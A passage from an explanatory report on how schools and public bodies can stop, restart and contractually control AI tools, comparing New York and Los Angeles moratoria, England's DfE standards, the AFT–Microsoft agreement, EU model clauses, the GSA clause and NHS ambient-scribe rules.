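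Public pressure mattered too. According to *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), the education department's March guidance restricted nothing, and parents then campaigned for a moratorium. The new policy also bars staff from using AI to grade pupils, decide on promotion or graduation, or counsel a pupil in crisis.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the city has stopped. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not named them, and that they admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using. Hidalgo names a few of the programs, including the reading program Amira. A teacher whose program isn't on a published list can't easily check whether the feature her pupils are using should be off.

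The terms for resuming use are vague. A coalition of pupils, teachers, parents, officials and experts will assess the moratorium and the pilots and recommend what to do in later school years. A separate review will bar any tool that isn't critical to learning. The announcement doesn't say whether passing that review will reopen a tool to younger pupils, or what happens if the year ends before the coalition agrees. The pilots take place only in high schools, so they can't provide the evidence that the mayor says is missing for younger children.

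New York City has previously restarted the use of an AI tool without settled terms. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that the city blocked ChatGPT on school networks, then reversed the decision in May 2023. The city did not announce a policy lab until October, to study, among other questions, the conditions under which AI could be used safely.

The Los Angeles school district restricted AI use by pupils in every grade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026), senior administrators did so on their own authority, in the spirit of a school board vote in June to limit screen time. Board members found out at a committee meeting on 2 September, after term had started. Kelly Gonez, a board member, had thought that older pupils could still use AI after lessons on digital responsibility, as last year's policy allowed. Another member, Nick Melvoin,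 didn't object to the restriction but was uncomfortable that the board had not authorised it. The administrators clearly had the technical ability to stop pupils' access, but the question was whether they had the right to decide.

Even so, their ability had limits. The district has no policy yet for pupils' use of their own devices, and pupils can still see the AI summaries in ordinary Google searches. bzh.life's *Школярам Лос-Анджелеса заблокували ШІ на навчальних пристроях*, a Ukrainian report based on The New York Times, says the district can't yet turn these summaries off completely. La Nación's *Los Ángeles prohíbe el uso de la IA en las escuelas* instead says the district treats them differently from chatbots. Both could be true, but only the first would mean that the district has the authority to stop the summaries and lacks the ability.

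Officials told the board that the restriction would last "until further notice". The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026) reports that it will stay in place while officials develop a pupil AI policy during the school year. La Nación lists privacy, safety, equity and teaching purpose as the matters to settle. These are sensible topics, but they are not yet conditions that anyone could test. It also isn't clear whether administrators could lift the restriction as quietly as they imposed it.

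### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Users had no say in the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, described earlier. The US Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, one of the models. The department used export-control powers, which exist to restrict foreign access to technology, not to stop unsafe AI.

According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

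Restoring access was much better organised than stopping it. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, the government validated the fix, and access came back in stages until 1 July, though no law required any of these steps.

A school whose office agent depended on Fable 5 would have been without the model for up to 19 days. The fix addressed the government's concern but did not establish that the agent still attached the right pupil's file. The new classifier might also have refused requests that the model used to handle. The school would therefore need to test the returning model as a new version and decide for itself whether to restart the agent.

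### Writing a restart rule

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" encourages people to see a stop as a single decisive act, which leaves little reason to plan for what follows. People probably also neglect this planning because stops often happen under pressure, when it is easier to agree that a tool should go off than on what would make it acceptable, and because nobody wants to approve a restart and be blamed if the fault returns. Without a rule for restarting, a tool tends to come back when the supplier announces a fix or someone changes the setting.

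For emergency orders by public authorities, Perez proposes that each order should state its reasons, the conditions for resumption and who may certify that they are met. A school can use the same idea on a smaller scale. If the office agent has sent one boy's support plan to another boy's mother, the restart rule might be:

1. **Decision.** The head decides, after hearing from the administrator who stopped the agent. The supplier gives evidence but has no vote.
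2. **Preservation.** Before anyone repairs the agent, IT staff copy the log, the queue, the settings and the version number.
3. **Evidence.** The supplier explains the cause, and school staff test the repair on the requests that went wrong.
4. **Stages.** The agent only drafts for a week, then sends internal mail, and only then writes to outside addresses.
5. **Deadline.** The head decides within ten school days. If she doesn't, the agent stays off and she tells staff why.
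6. **Notice.** The school tells the person who reported the fault what it found.

The third point leaves open how much testing is enough. In the earlier example of the AI tutor, a missed fault did 20 times as much harm as a needless halt, so the tutor should stay off until the chance that the fault remains is below 1 in 21.

Suppose the supplier reports a fix, and the school thinks it is as likely as not to have worked. If a surviving fault would show up in one test chat in ten, then after n clean chats the chance that it is still there is

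0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

If a surviving fault would show up in one chat in ten, the chance that it remains falls below 1 in 21 once 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05, which takes 29 clean chats. If it would show up in only one chat in a hundred, 299 are needed. But if the school kept a log and can replay the messages that triggered the fault, it might appear half the time, and five clean replays would be enough. Replays test only the known fault, so the school should still try some ordinary chats in case the repair has broken something else.

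The deadline needs a default outcome in case nobody decides by then. Perez wants emergency orders to expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. This makes sense when a government is interrupting someone else's business. For a school's own tools, it is safer for the tool to stay off until someone decides, just as releasing a machine's emergency stop must not start the machine. The deadline still matters because some pupils may depend on the tool, for example to read worksheets, and they need a replacement or a decision.

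## What schools require of suppliers

A school can decide who may stop an AI tutor and who may restart it, but the supplier has to build the stop button. Suppliers are more likely to do so if a law, a standard or a large customer requires it. Two documents from 2026 show how far such requirements currently go in schools: England's product safety standards for generative AI, and an agreement that Microsoft signed with the training academy of an American teachers' union.

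### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards are written mainly for suppliers and are guidance, not law. The department first published them in January 2025 as "expectations", without prescribing how to meet them, and renamed them "standards" a year later. *Schools* (Bailey, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes them as safeguards that developers "must meet", but their wording mixes "must" with "should" and "we expect", and they set no penalty for a supplier that ignores them. Some of the laws they refer to, such as data protection law, do bind suppliers, but a school that wants the standards themselves to bind its supplier has to write them into the contract.

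For products that pupils use, the supplier should record prompts and responses and send the safeguarding alerts described earlier. During set-up, the product should require the school to enter contact details for its safeguarding lead, and should confirm them before activation. It should then send high-risk alerts to that person "within an agreed timescale". This guards against the common failure of alerts going to someone who has left the school.

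The school and the supplier have to agree the timescale themselves. One working day would meet the standard but be too slow to help in an emergency, so a school should ask for a timescale in minutes during school hours and a separate arrangement for nights. The standards refer to a single safeguarding lead, who will sometimes be ill, so the school should also name a deputy.

Products should also produce reports that non-expert staff can understand and that don't add too much to their work. The standards don't define "too much", and their long list of distress signs includes references to anxiety or depression, spikes in night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session. A pupil drafting a health-education essay about anxiety would show one of these signs. Suppliers can send staff fewer alerts by grading the response, so that a mild sign leads to a link to a support page and only a serious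 one reaches the safeguarding lead. But the standards set no limit on false alarms, and the number of these largely determines whether staff have time to read the real alerts.

The standards don't give teachers a live view of conversations. Teachers get reports on each pupil's use, which don't directly disclose what the pupil wrote. This protects the pupil's privacy, but a teacher who sees "high emotional engagement" beside a name can't tell from the report whether the pupil is lonely or was practising a role-play in French. To find out, someone would have to check the log, which the standards restrict to authorised staff. The standards don't specify how long the supplier must keep the log.

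### A lock without a button

The standards' closest equivalent to a stop control is a time limit. A product should first encourage the pupil to take breaks, then enforce a limit she can't bypass. When she reaches it, the product should end the session and block further use until a teacher or administrator resets it. A teacher can override the limit, but the product should record her reason.

In most respects the time limit is a proper stop, because the pupil can't talk the tutor out of it and only staff can lift it. But it takes effect only when the time runs out. If the tutor starts explaining fractions wrongly in the fifth minute, a 40-minute limit lets it continue for another 35 minutes. The standards don't require a control that lets a teacher stop the tutor at any time, for one pupil or for the class. They do expect administrators to be able to give users different permission levels,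 which might let an administrator remove a pupil's access, but they list this under security, not as a way to halt a faulty tool.

A school could ask its supplier to add the missing control. This should take fairly little work, because a product that meets the standards already has a lock that staff can open and pupils can't. The supplier mainly needs to add a button that closes it.

A timed lock can also cut off a pupil in distress, who may be among the most likely to reach the limit because refusing to end sessions is a listed sign of distress. The product should direct her to human help, but the standards don't cover what happens if she reaches the limit during that conversation. Before buying, a school should find out whether the help message and the alert still work after the session ends.

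Far fewer of the standards apply to tools that only staff use. The marking system and the office agent mostly come under the parts on security, data protection, testing and governance. Under the standards, suppliers should test new versions before release, which could have prevented the faulty marking update in the earlier example. But the standards have no part on tools that take actions, so a supplier could meet all of them with an office agent that nobody at the school can pause.

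### The Microsoft agreement

The *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a binding agreement from the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) set up the academy in 2025 through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). The union is therefore setting rules for its own partners, which is a reason to read the text closely. Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic adopted the standard in November for Claude for Teachers, which has no tools for pupils.

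The agreement covers generative AI products that a company designs and markets mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose software for productivity, communication, search and workplace assistance, even when schools license it. The version Anthropic signed, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard MOA* (2026), has the same exclusion.

An AI tutor that Microsoft built for schools would be covered. The office agent probably wouldn't be if it ran on ordinary business email software, although it can take more irreversible actions than the other two example tools. The marking system would be covered only if it used generative AI and its supplier had signed.

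In Securly's data, pupils mostly used AI tools from companies that haven't signed an agreement with the union. Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) reports that the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and had no agreement with Google or Meta. It adds that Anthropic's agreement wouldn't necessarily cover education tools that other companies build on Claude.

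**Human review.** Principle 4, on human oversight, bars covered systems from making decisions for teachers and pupils "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". Allowing for review is weaker than requiring it. A marking tool that released grades immediately but had a page where a teacher could check them would arguably comply. However, AFT said in its press release that AI "cannot make decisions without human oversight".

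The agreement also prohibits some uses of AI, including automated grading without human review and automated decisions about discipline or placement. It doesn't require the software to block these uses. The academy agrees to teach educators not to use AI in these ways, but a trained teacher with many essays to grade may still accept the software's grades without reviewing them.

**Tools that take actions.** Stricter rules apply to agents, meaning any AI feature that can start, approve, send, change or carry out actions for a user. A school must be able to disable these features for pupils. If an action has consequences outside the supplier's own systems, such as an email to a university, the feature must stay off for pupils until an authorised administrator turns it on. It must also have limited permissions, "appropriate human oversight" and complete logs. Software that detects self-harm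 or bullying can stay on by default if any such outside action requires human review or controls that the school has approved.

This default is the strongest part of the agreement, because the feature stays off if a district misses an email or postpones a decision. But it protects only pupils. The requirement for permissions and logs covers "any such capability", which may include agents that staff use, though a supplier could argue that the whole passage concerns pupils. The agreement also doesn't define appropriate oversight, or require that anyone be able to pause an agent partway through a task or undo what it has done.

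The agreement requires that administrators be able to turn products on or off by grade, age and use, with stricter settings for children under 13. It gives teachers no control of their own, so a teacher has to find an administrator if the AI tutor goes wrong during a lesson. It also sets no time limit for a switch to take effect.

A supplier can't activate a feature that acts autonomously or collects new data without giving notice and a way to manage the settings. Apart from the rule on outside actions for pupils, this seems to let new features arrive switched on. A post on an identified website can count as notice, so a school could still find out late, like the Ohio principal who learned about Gemini in Classroom from a news story. (The academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but none of the ten principles sets such a period for new features. It may be left over from an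 earlier draft.)

**Logs.** The general rules require logs showing who opened which data and when. These logs must be kept for at least 180 days and protected from changes by ordinary users, but they don't have to contain the conversations. Each school decides how long the supplier keeps prompts and responses, and the academy intends to delete its own at the end of every session unless it has a specific educational reason to keep them. With that setting, someone investigating a complaint in March could probably establish that a pupil had used the tutor in January, but not what it told her. England's standards cover the conversations but set no minimum period for keeping logs. A school therefore needs its contract to require logs of the conversations and to set a minimum period for keeping them.

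Sources differ on whether a district must opt in to these protections. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would take effect in every district on 1 November whether or not the district did anything. The agreement applies them to a customer "who has opted in" by asking the supplier to add them to its contract. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, is closer to the agreement, saying that districts can add the terms from 1 November without renegotiating or renewing.

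Smith may have meant that the offer would take effect everywhere. But Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that by December about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the terms, which suggests that not every district already had them. A district should request the terms and keep the written reply.

### The requirements side by side

For comparison, the table also includes the checklist that the academy's privacy officer must complete before the academy itself uses a product, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will apply in education from December 2027. A school could copy the academy's checklist.

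| | Live view | Alerts | Logs | Stop by teacher | Stop by administrator | Restart | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's standards, for pupils' tools | No | To supervisors and the safeguarding lead | Prompts and responses, no set period | No, only a time limit | Permission levels only | Staff reset the time limit | Supplier's own evidence |
| Microsoft agreement | No | None to school staff | Access to data, for 180 days; actions by agents | No | Yes, by product, age and use | No conditions | Outside certificates and yearly security tests |
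| Academy's checklist | No | Review of crisis procedures | Test of the log tools | No | Record of who can turn each control on or off | No conditions | Privacy officer confirms 25 items |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Supervisors must be able to monitor | None specified | Automatic, for at least six months | Yes, if the school makes her the supervisor | Yes, on the same terms | No conditions | Public authorities |

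Neither school document requires a live view, although ordinary classroom software already shows teachers every pupil's screen. Only the AI Act would let a teacher stop a tool at will, subject to the limits described earlier. None of the four documents sets conditions for restarting a tool after a fault. A school would do best to combine the alerts from England, the default setting for pupils' agents from the Microsoft agreement and the stop from the AI Act, and then write its own restart rule.

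### Whether a school can enforce the terms

Randi Weingarten, the president of the AFT, says that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list". England's standards fit that description fairly well until a school puts them in a contract. A district that has added the Microsoft terms to its contract can seek damages, and can end the contract if the company fails to fix a serious breach. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate, says this begins to level the playing field between schools and technology companies.

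The remedies are slow and limited. A district can claim only what its own agreement with Microsoft or the law allows, so any existing cap on damages would presumably still apply. The academy must give the company a "reasonable" time to fix a breach, and can't remove the company from the standard for unfinished repairs if it is working on them diligently. The agreement contains no automatic pause, although Microsoft's fact sheet gives the rule as "fix violations, or AI use is paused or ended". A district or the academy can go to court immediately to prevent serious ongoing harm, but court action takes far longer than a lesson.

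Microsoft can also leave the standard with 60 days' notice, and the agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it. Terms a district has already added to its own contract should still apply if Microsoft leaves or the agreement expires, which is a good reason to add them early.

A district also has to find out that a breach has happened. If a company trained a model on pupils' work, it would do so on its own computers, so the district would have to rely mainly on an annual statement, signed by a senior officer, that the company provides if the academy asks. Sparks raises a related worry about the de-identified usage data that Microsoft may use to improve its products. Studies show that AI models can often identify people in anonymised data by combining small details. An off switch is much easier to check, because an administrator can press it and see whether the tutor stops. Schools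 that care about enforcement should therefore value the terms they can test themselves, even if they get less publicity than the ban on training.

An off switch is also less useful if turning off AI means losing other services, because schools then have a strong reason not to use it. In November, Education Week reported that Google had demanded that schools accept pupils' use of AI if they wanted to keep Google Search and its document tools. Keierleber writes that 39 Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate. Under the Microsoft agreement, users can turn off a product's memory "without losing access to the service", but districts have no similar promise that they can turn off an AI product and keep their other services. Any school can ask a supplier for that promise.

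The unions see the contract as second best to legislation. Weingarten hopes the safeguards will one day be "embedded in law" (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*), and Mulgrew would like the federal government to step in. Legislation would help most with companies that don't want to sign a contract.

### Suppliers that check themselves

In England, a supplier can declare that its product meets the standards without anyone else checking. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, did so nine days after the January update, with a table covering each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the Department for Education develop the standards. Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials, says its AI tools go further than the standards require (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*).

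Both companies' claims are about tools for teachers, which the monitoring part of the standards doesn't cover, so the claims can be accurate even if the products never send an alert. The products may still be good, and people who helped to write a rule presumably understand it.

Honest suppliers may also read the same standard differently. The department is working with Oxford researchers on a guide to what the standards mean in practice, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites visual examples based on imagined products. Until there is an agreed example of, for instance, a report that doesn't burden staff too much, each supplier can decide that its own report qualifies.

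Microsoft's agreement requires independent certificates, which is an advantage. The certificates Microsoft already holds mostly concern security and privacy. The one closest to supervision is ISO 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI systems, and Microsoft doesn't yet have it for its education products. The target date is 31 December 2027, nearly 16 months into a two-year agreement. Even then, the certificate would be evidence about the company's procedures and wouldn't establish that a particular switch stops a particular AI tutor.

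The British government now plans to check products itself. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported in October that it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by 10 November ministers had announced that the department would run the scheme and might make it compulsory if too few suppliers joined. The proposals followed a report by the data protection regulator that found recurring failures to comply. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that they cover AI tutoring tools and the systems that hold schools' pupil records. They would therefore apply to the AI tutor and perhaps to some of the software that an office agent works in.

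An AI tutor with no stop button for teachers could be certified if assessors test products against the January standards as they stand, because those standards do not require one.

The department may achieve more as a customer. In April it invited companies to bid to develop AI tutors for pupils in Years 9 and 10 (aged 13 to 15), with up to eight companies testing tools under teacher supervision from the summer. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* gives 2027 as the target for making successful tools available nationally. The department could refuse to pay for a tutor that a teacher can't stop. A supplier that built this control for the contract would probably keep it in the version it sells to other customers.

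### The work left to small schools

The academy's checklist gives a buyer 25 items to complete before launch and another ten each year. If each item took an hour, approving one product would take 25 hours. A district that did this once for 50 schools would spend half an hour per school. A primary school buying six AI products on its own would spend 150 hours, or about four weeks of work for someone who probably also teaches.

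This comes on top of the check of filtering and monitoring that schools and colleges should already do at least once a year, according to *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026). Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) quotes the education minister Paul Waugh as saying that schools want to be certain the products they buy are safe. Few small schools have anyone who could confirm a product's safety alone.

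A central certificate would remove duplicated work, such as reviewing a supplier's encryption or security tests. But roughly half of the academy's 25 items depend on the school, because only it can choose the settings for its age groups, train its staff and record who can turn each control on or off. Even a perfect certificate would leave a small school with about 12 hours' work per product. Using two AI tools instead of six would save the school more time than the certificate would.

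The Microsoft agreement is easy to adopt because it places no new duties on districts, so a district can add all ten principles to its contract and still have no one monitoring the AI tutor.

### Whether pupils should use AI at all

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for New York's moratorium, told Keierleber that the Microsoft standard was "a giant nothingburger" because it didn't address AI's effects on pupils' well-being and learning. She is right about learning, because nothing in the agreement requires products to help pupils learn. The agreement does ban companion chatbots and features that keep pupils engaged for longer than a task needs. It also commits Microsoft to funding an independent study within 12 months. The study will examine how well the products work for different groups of pupils, including those with disabilities, which is a different question from whether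 pupils learn more with the products than without them.

England's standards go further. Under them, an AI tutor should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Suppliers should also publish a plan for tracking the product's effects on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure. This is better than nothing, but the evidence would arrive after pupils had started using the tool, and the supplier would be responsible for publishing it.

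The union leaders who negotiated the Microsoft agreement still support limits on children's use of AI. Mulgrew supports New York's restrictions and wants trained teachers to examine the tools before the city considers lifting the restrictions. Weingarten backed the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles, according to K-12 Dive, and has called for a ban on AI tools for elementary pupils. Even Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, says casual use without a teacher's oversight can hold pupils back, although he considers AI valuable when it helps them explore their material in more depth.

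Safety terms limit harm but don't show that a product is beneficial, so a district can accept the terms and still refuse the product. The district needs working controls whether or not it buys the product. Los Angeles decided against AI for its pupils, but officials still had to disable the AI summaries in Google searches on school devices.

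## What public-sector and health contracts require, and how to test it

Neither of the 2026 school documents provides for a button that lets a teacher stop an AI tutor at any moment, so a school that wants one has to ask for it in the contract. It can borrow some of the wording from the European Commission's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems, and from a clause the US government started using in October 2026. Both cover human intervention, but neither sets a time limit for stopping a tool, and a buyer needs that limit to test a stop properly.

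### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* (February 2025) contains a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for other systems and a commentary. It updates the first set, which a Commission-supported network of public buyers published in September 2023. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document, not its official position. Once a buyer attaches them to a contract, they bind the supplier like any other term.

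The table shows how the full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), deals with supervision.

| | Required once the clauses are in the contract | Optional, or left for the buyer to write |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Automatic recording of events; the supplier keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends, then hands them over | Access to the logs in real time |
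| Oversight | Staff can monitor the system and disregard, override or reverse its output | Annex F, a list of specific oversight measures |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state | How fast it acts, whom it affects and who may use it |
| Testing | Tests before delivery, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks | The measures and pass marks |
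| Later checks | Cooperation with audits | An entry in a public register of AI systems |

The rule on logs improves on the AI Act's six-month minimum when the supplier controls the log and the contract lasts longer than that. But without the optional live access, an exam board would have to ask the supplier for the log, which is too slow if a batch is already going wrong.

The wording on stopping closely follows Article 14 of the Act, including the phrase "appropriate and proportionate". The clauses are better for the buyer in one respect, because they require measures "embedded in the AI System", whereas the Act lets a supplier leave some oversight measures to the deploying organisation. However, the preceding paragraph of the clauses refers to "one or both of the following types of measures" but lists none. In the Act, this list is what lets the supplier pass measures on. A buyer should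 delete the reference to it, or a supplier may argue that the list still applies.

Annex F could hold the details that the main text leaves out, but it contains only an instruction to describe the measures there, and the paragraph that refers to it is optional. A buyer can therefore sign the full set of clauses without agreeing any details about stopping the tool.

The clauses also define delivery as the moment when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions. They include no procedure for the buyer to accept or reject the system, because the Commission expects the main contract to cover acceptance, payment and liability. An acceptance test, a trial that the buyer runs before accepting the system, therefore has to go in the main contract.

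After delivery, the buyer can audit the supplier once a calendar year, and again after a "substantial modification". Auditors can interview staff and visit the supplier's premises. If they find a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer pays for the audit, including a fee for the supplier's costs unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations.

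A substantial modification is hard to recognise. The definition covers unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or purpose. The marking update that dropped second pages would arguably qualify because it made the marks less accurate, but nobody knew it had this effect when the supplier installed it.

### The light version

An AI tutor that only explains fractions is probably not high-risk, so a school would normally start from the light version. The official Finnish text of that version, the European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), has the same duties on logs and stopping as the full version, and the same optional parts. A school can therefore get a contractual right to a stop button even when Article 14 doesn't apply to the tool.

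The light version gives the buyer fewer ways to check the supplier. It requires no quality management system or formal assessment before delivery, and it has no section on audits, according to Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*. (According to the same comparison, the light version also lacks an option for handing over risk information when the contract ends, but the Finnish text includes one.) The supplier must still provide the information needed to show compliance, and must test the system in the school's own environment on request. For a stop button, that test is more useful than an audit, because a teacher learns more about the button by pressing it than an auditor does by reading the supplier's procedures.

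The light version is stricter in two respects. It requires suppliers to help the buyer assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights, and to help explain the system's part in decisions about individuals. Both duties are optional in the full version, perhaps because the AI Act already has rules on these matters for high-risk systems.

### Who should fill in the blanks

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy and security "an empty shell" because all of its substance belongs in annexes that are blank or nearly blank. He made the same complaint about Annex F in 2023. A buyer without technical staff will probably refer to a standard or ask bidders to propose their own measures. Either way, he argues, the buyer takes its rules from others. A school that asked bidders to propose ways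 to stop their tools would presumably receive a description of what each product already does.

He also doubts that the clauses help skilled buyers much, since anyone able to complete the annexes could have written something similar without them. He worries more about complacency, because a head who has attached nineteen pages of European clauses to a contract may believe that someone has dealt with the risks of AI.

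There is a reasonable case for leaving some blanks. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains that AI contracts have no standard form because so much depends on the use, the technology and the commercial terms. A five-second limit makes sense for the AI tutor but achieves little for the marking system, where blocking the release of marks matters more than stopping the marking quickly. Even the light version may be too much for some purchases, such as a tool that drafts marketing text for staff to check, as noted in the Oregon comparison.

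A shared framework is also useful, despite its gaps. The lawyer Alex Wall writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses are rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private companies. If so, suppliers will see the same headings in contracts from many customers and may prepare better answers.

These arguments justify leaving a number out of the main text, but I think Sanchez-Graells is right that they don't justify leaving out examples. He suggests a library of developed options for each annex, so that a buyer could take the tutor's version of Annex F and change what didn't fit. The buyer would keep its flexibility, and a small school would have something to copy. Standards will fill part of the gap. The draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, has a section on events that help the deploying organisation monitor a system, which a buyer could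 cite when asking for logs, but the buyer would still have to decide how quickly a tutor must stop for 30 pupils.

### American federal rules, and two other approaches

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It treats a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must provide human oversight and a way to intervene, and they must stop using a system that doesn't meet the memo's minimum practices. A companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, directed agencies to put certain terms in their contracts, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026).

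The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency for the federal government, issued a final clause containing such terms on 28 September 2026, after drafts in March and June. The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October as a temporary departure from the agency's regulations. The formal rulemaking is separate, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

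MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause requires the supplier of a large language model to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A supplier could argue that a control isn't commercially reasonable because it costs too much to build. The traceability requirement is more specific. If a system retrieves documents or acts in several steps, users must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded, and administrators must have an audit trail. If an office agent sent the wrong boy's support plan, the summary could show which file it opened. The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

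The government can also suspend its use of a model "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The June draft had allowed suspension until the supplier satisfactorily addressed the performance problems. The final wording gives agencies more freedom to stop, but it drops the only hint of a condition for restarting. An agency that exercises this legal right still needs a technical means of turning the model off.

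Three limits matter to anyone thinking of copying the clause:

- Logs may belong to the supplier. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the definition of "Data Outputs" excludes logs and metadata. The government owns its data and can have it deleted at the end of a contract, but those rights may not extend to the logs. The EU clauses, by contrast, require the supplier to hand them over.
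- The clause covers only large language models. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was for contracts for AI capabilities in general. An essay-marking program built on older statistical methods would fall outside the final version.
- A supplier has up to 72 hours to report a serious breach of the clause after learning of it. For a tutor that can't be stopped, this could mean three more days of lessons. Some deadlines in the March draft were as short as one hour.

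The clause also excludes AI that a contractor uses only in its own internal work. A testing company that marks exams with its own software, without supplying that software to the buyer, might claim this exclusion. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has separate model clauses for suppliers that use AI while providing a service and for suppliers that provide an AI system. An exam board that buys a marking service instead of software needs the first set.

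The American clause has one term worth copying. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that a contractor remains responsible even when another company controls the underlying model. With a similar term, a school could hold the supplier of its AI tutor to the stop requirement without having to prove which company's software had failed.

The 2025 procurement standard from the engineering organisation IEEE, IEEE 3119, describes a process rather than a set of clauses. A public buyer defines the problem, evaluates the supplier and the product, negotiates the contract and then monitors it. This order is useful because a school that decides what the stop function must achieve before it sees a demonstration is less likely to accept whatever stop button the product has.

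### An AI note-taker in the consulting room

Some doctors now use AI tools that listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. NHS England calls these tools ambient scribing products and published guidance on them in April 2025. Clinicians are expected to review each draft, and correct it if necessary, before anyone acts on it. The clinician therefore has the approving role described at the beginning.

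England's clinical safety standards require the manufacturer of health software to assess the risks of its product (DCB0129), and the organisation that deploys it to assess the risks of using it in its own setting (DCB0160). The deploying organisation must also keep a log of known hazards and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A hospital or surgery therefore has a named person to monitor the tool after purchase, whereas few schools have one for an AI tutor.

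What the tool records depends on the contract. Contracts Finder, the British government's contracts website, lists the requirements for a pilot of one such product, Magic Notes. The pilot's users were inspectors, not clinicians, but the job is similar. Each summary had to come with the full transcript and the recording, and the tool had to work both online and offline.

When a note is wrong, staff can use the recording and transcript to trace the error. Suppose a patient has no chest pain, but the note says she does. If the transcript shows that she denied having it, the software introduced the error when it summarized the transcript. If the transcript also shows her reporting chest pain, only the recording can show whether the software misheard her or she misspoke. The recording is also more private than the transcript or the note, so a clinic has to choose how long to keep it. Keeping it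 for a few weeks would let clinicians check a disputed note without building a permanent archive of patients' voices.

An administrator's switch can't reach a tablet that has no connection, so a clinician who records offline needs a control on the device itself. A surgery's contract could give her a pause button that immediately turns off the microphone and shows that it is off, and require her to use it whenever a patient asks. The practice manager could have a second switch that stops the tool for the whole surgery, and each device could block new recordings after a day offline.

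The safe state here is an ordinary consultation in which the clinician types her own notes. The software has to label the half-written draft as incomplete. Otherwise a colleague who reads it next month may assume the patient never mentioned what they discussed after the pause.

Checking notes against recordings is slow. If a surgery's consultations last ten minutes, checking 300 notes takes 50 hours, and by the sampling rule given earlier, finding no errors in them would rule out only an error rate above about 1%. The safety officer might check 30 notes a month, which takes five hours, and use the log to choose some of them. Notes from a clinician who hasn't changed a single draft for weeks are a good place to start, because she may have stopped reading the drafts, though the tool may also be excellent.

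### Turning a vague promise into a testable clause

A contract might state that "the system shall allow human oversight". A supplier could meet this with one on/off setting in an administrator's console, and a school would struggle to prove a breach. The clause below, invented as an illustration, replaces that wording for the AI tutor. A school would need legal advice to fit it into a full contract.

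1. The class teacher can stop the tutor for one pupil or for the whole class from her lesson screen. The safeguarding lead, the head and the IT administrator can stop it for one pupil or the whole school. None of them needs the supplier's help.
2. Five seconds after a stop, no new text from the model appears on any affected screen, including other devices on which the pupil is logged in.
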